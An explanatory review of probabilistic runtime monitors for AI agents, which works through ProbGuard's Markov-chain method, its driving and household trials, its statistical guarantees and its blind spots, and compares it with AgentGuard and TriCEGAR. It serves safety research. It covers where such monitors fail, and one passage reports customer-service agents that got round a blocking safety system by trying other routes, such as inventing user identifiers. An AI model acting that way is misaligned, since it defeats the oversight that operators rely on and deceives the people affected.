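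3. Smooth the counts, so that a possible move doesn't get a probability of zero just because it never appeared in the recordings.
4. Calculate the probability of staying safe from each state.
5. While the agent is working, look up its current state and intervene if this probability is below a threshold θ.

The smoothed probability of moving from state i to state j is

p(j | i) = (n_ij + 1) / (n_i + k_i)

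where n_ij is the number of recorded moves from i to j, n_i is the number of all moves from i, and k_i is the number of different moves that are possible from i. Impossible moves, such as from a collision to a safe arrival, keep a probability of zero. Smoothing has a large effect on states with few visits. If four moves are possible, one that never occurred gets a probability of about 0.5% after 184 visits, but 17% after two.

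The probability of staying safe follows a recursion much like the HMM's backward recursion:

safe(s) = Σ p(s′ | s) · safe(s′), summed over the possible next states s′

It is 0 for an unsafe state and 1 for a safe ending. Suppose that the stove is on. From the kitchen, the robot finishes and turns the stove off with probability 0.8, or leaves with probability 0.2. Once away, it returns in time with probability 0.7 and stays away too long with probability 0.3. Then

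safe(kitchen) = 0.8 + 0.2 · safe(away)

safe(away) = 0.7 · safe(kitchen)

The solutions are 0.93 for the kitchen and 0.65 for being away. With θ at 0.9, ProbGuard intervenes as soon as the robot leaves. The calculation needs a safe ending or a time limit, because a chain that runs forever and can always reach an unsafe state will eventually reach one.

An intervention can stop the task or add a warning to the agent's prompt. The warning gives the rule, the current state and the evidence for the risk, but the agent can ignore it. Since the chain doesn't change during use, ProbGuard can store the answer for each state. With 32 states, looking up an answer took less than 50 milliseconds.

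### Warnings in driving scenarios

Wang and Wei tested ProbGuard on Apollo, a driving system that combines neural networks with hand-written rules and contains no language model. They fitted a chain to 30 recorded runs for each scenario. They added a countdown to the state because some traffic rules have deadlines, such as stopping within ten seconds when a yellow light and a stop line are ahead. The table gives the average number of seconds between the first warning and the violation.

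| Violation | θ = 0.3 | θ = 0.5 | θ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow light | 15.84 | 15.84 | 15.84 |
| Red light, scenario A | 13.41 | 13.41 | 13.41 |
| Red light, scenario B | 0.01 | 0.01 | 15.15 |
| Red light, scenario C | 6.22 | 9.33 | 21.06 |
| Collision, scenario A | 0.34 | 1.76 | 23.87 |
| Collision, scenario B | 12.57 | 23.02 | 38.66 |
| Traffic jam | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| **Safe runs with a false alarm** | **0%** | **75%** | **100%** |

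ProbGuard warned of every violation, but its longest warning, which came 38.66 seconds ahead, was at a threshold that also raised an alarm on every safe run. At the threshold with no false alarms, the longest of the seven warnings came 15.84 seconds ahead, and three came less than one second ahead. The safe runs came from six scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample of driving situations and each counted as one test, the absence of false alarms would still be consistent with an actual false-alarm rate as high as 39%.

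The yellow-light warning came almost six seconds before the ten-second countdown could have started. ProbGuard may have detected an early sign of trouble, or the chain may only have learned that this scenario usually ends in a violation. Testing it on safe runs of the same scenario would help distinguish these explanations. The safe runs in the trial covered situations such as lane changes and pedestrian crossings.

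Wang and Wei call the risk estimates well calibrated, which would mean that about 47% of situations with an estimated risk of 47% end in a violation. The false alarms make this doubtful. If the estimates were well calibrated, at least half of the runs whose estimated risk ever exceeded 50% would end in a violation. With θ at 0.5, ProbGuard flagged 75% of safe runs, so violating runs could make up half of the flagged runs only if at least 43% of all runs ended in a violation. In ordinary driving, where violations are much rarer, such estimates would greatly exaggerate the risk.

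They also compared ProbGuard with REDriver, an earlier monitor that measures how close a car is to breaking a rule. With θ at 0.3, ProbGuard warned earlier than REDriver's most sensitive setting in two scenarios, later in three and at the same time in two. It is hard to say which monitor is better without REDriver's false-alarm rate.

### Safety and unfinished tasks in the household trial

The household trial used an agent driven by GPT-4o-mini, a small language model, in a simulated home. Wang and Wei again fitted each chain to 30 runs, this time for each task. Stopping the agent at the first alarm makes it safer partly because it does less. For comparison, the last column shows the unsafe rate if tasks were cancelled at random instead, with the same number completed. Random cancellation would reduce unsafe and completed runs in the same proportion.

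| Response to an alarm | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks | Unsafe runs with random cancelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 40.6% | 59.4% | – |
| Stop, θ = 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% | 33.5% |
| Stop, θ = 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% | 28.1% |
| Stop, θ = 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% | 13.9% |
| Stop, θ = 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% | 7.1% |
| Warn the agent, θ = 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% | 32.7% |

ProbGuard did better than random cancelling at every threshold, so its alarms were informative. Warning the agent gave the best balance between safety and task completion, cutting unsafe behaviour by 65.37% and keeping 80.4% of the completions achieved without a monitor. With warnings, the agent finished fewer than half of its tasks.

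It is less clear how much the chain contributed to the warnings' benefit. Each warning reminds the agent of a safety rule, which might help whenever it arrives. Sending the same number of reminders at random moments would show how much the chain's timing matters.

### What the statistical guarantee covers

ProbGuard's guarantee is of a kind called "probably approximately correct". With enough recorded runs, there is a probability of at least 1 − δ that

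| safe probability in the learned chain − safe probability in the true chain | ≤ ε

Wang and Wei calculate that, for an error ε of 0.1 at 95% confidence, the driving chains need 185 to 1,016 runs and the household chains 530 to 100,000. They acknowledge that the 30 they used were too few to certify the chains. They chose that number to test whether the monitor was useful with a realistic amount of data.

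The minimum of 185 is also the number of complete runs that a standard formula requires to estimate any single probability to within 10 percentage points. For 30 runs, the formula gives a margin of about 25 points, so a chain with an estimated safety of 70% could have a true safety anywhere from about 45% to 95%.

The household and driving chains need different numbers of runs because small errors in the transition probabilities can have large effects. Suppose a car has a 0.001% chance of moving to danger at each step, the same chance of moving to safety, and otherwise stays in its current state. It eventually reaches danger half the time. If the chance of moving to danger were 0.002% instead, it would reach danger two thirds of the time. In the driving chains, the car similarly stays in its current state in more than 99.9% of steps.

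With smoothing, a guarantee for every property would therefore require an impractical number of driving runs. Wang and Wei use unsmoothed counts for driving and accept a weaker guarantee that covers only the monitored property. But without smoothing, any move missing from the recordings has zero probability in the surrogate. A route to danger that occurs in 1% of runs has a 74% chance of being absent from all 30 runs.

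Even a certified chain could be badly wrong about rare dangers. If the true risk is 1%, the chain could estimate anything from 0 to 11% and still be within the permitted error. Reducing the error to 0.1 percentage points would take roughly 10,000 times as many runs, or at least 1.8 million for a driving chain.

### What the chosen states leave out

The guarantee compares the learned chain with a "true" chain over the same states, so it assumes that such a chain describes the agent. Wang and Wei acknowledge that it doesn't cover errors from a poor choice of facts. For example, the stove chain can't represent a toaster fire. If somebody hides malicious instructions in a message to the robot, the robot's state may still be "stove off, in the kitchen", with the same estimated risk as before.

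When a state leaves out relevant facts, what happens next can also depend on the past. A Markov chain can't represent this because its next move depends only on its current state. The stove chain records whether the robot has been away for ten minutes, but not whether it has been away for one minute or nine. The earlier calculation gives a 65% chance of staying safe in both cases, although a robot that has been away for nine minutes is in more danger. More recordings would improve the estimate of the average over these situations, but wouldn't distinguish between them.

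Adding a countdown, as in the driving trial, fixes this problem. However, each new yes-or-no fact can double the number of states, which leaves fewer recorded visits to each. Testers can look for missing facts by checking whether the next move from a state depends on how the agent got there. Thirty runs may be too few to detect such dependence in states the agent rarely visits.

The monitor also needs correct facts. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) calculates an upper limit on the chance of a violation when the detectors that supply the facts can fail. When two detectors each miss 1% of personal data leaks, 0.01% of leaks get past both if their errors are independent, but up to 1% do if the detectors tend to fail together. The calculated limit holds however the errors are correlated.

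Finally, the agent in use has to behave like the agent in the recordings. ProbGuard doesn't update its chain during use, so a new version of the language model or an unfamiliar kitchen could make the chain inaccurate. The monitor's warnings can also change the agent's behaviour, and the agent in the recordings received none.

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of customer-service agents in which another safety system blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. When the system blocked one route, they tried others, for example by inventing user identifiers. A chain fitted before the blocking began would have little or no data on such behaviour.

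### Learning while the agent runs

*AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) updates the surrogate during operation. The developer defines the states and actions, and AgentGuard counts which states follow each action. The result is a Markov decision process, a Markov chain with a choice of actions in each state. After each update, a program calculates quantities such as the highest achievable probability of success or the lowest expected number of steps.

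Continuous updating could help AgentGuard follow gradual changes, but the system has few observations at the start, when an alarm might matter most. It could also come to treat harmful behaviour as normal if the agent repeats it. Koohestani demonstrates the system on an agent that repairs software but doesn't measure how many failures it detects or how well its probabilities match the agent's behaviour.

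The choice of actions also complicates the results. Suppose an agent can use one tool with a 1% chance of failure or another with a 90% chance. The minimum probability of failure is 1%, even if the agent always picks the worse tool. An alarm based on the minimum would miss the problem, while one based on the maximum would go off even if the agent always picked the better tool. Predicting what a particular agent will do requires a model of how it chooses.

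A follow-up, *TriCEGAR* (Koohestani, Görpelioğlu and colleagues, 2026), learns the states from recordings instead of asking developers to define them. A decision tree groups situations by which tool the agent is likely to use next. This can miss differences that matter for safety. For example, the agent may use the same email tool to send a file to a colleague as to a stranger.

Koohestani and colleagues tested their monitor on a simple program that reads and writes files, using 1,000 normal runs and 1,000 with planted anomalies. The monitor detected runs with an unusual length or an unusual balance of reading and writing, but the check on that balance raised many false alarms. They suggest that some states covered situations that were too different. They plan to split such states automatically but have not yet built that part.

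### Few trials, and fewer rare cases

There are few studies of this kind. Dantas and colleagues searched six databases in May 2026 and included 38 studies on specifying, checking or enforcing the safety of language-model agents. They classified only ProbGuard as probabilistic. A second search in September found ten earlier studies that the first had missed and that also seemed to qualify, including AgentGuard. They gave their lowest certainty rating to ProbGuard's result of 15.84 seconds without false alarms, meaning that larger studies would probably find a substantially different figure.

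A monitor can be useful even if its probabilities are wrong, as long as it ranks dangerous states above safe ones and somebody chooses a suitable threshold. The household results suggest that ProbGuard does this for common failures. Unsafe behaviour occurred in about 41% of unmonitored runs, so 30 recordings would contain about 12 examples on average. But they would almost certainly contain no examples of a failure that occurs once in 10,000 runs.

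Researchers could use a simulator to test rare states directly. They could start the agent in one, such as nine minutes away from a lit stove, run it 185 times and compare the share of safe endings with the chain's estimate. They could then measure fidelity in that state without waiting for it to occur, but only for states they had thought to test.
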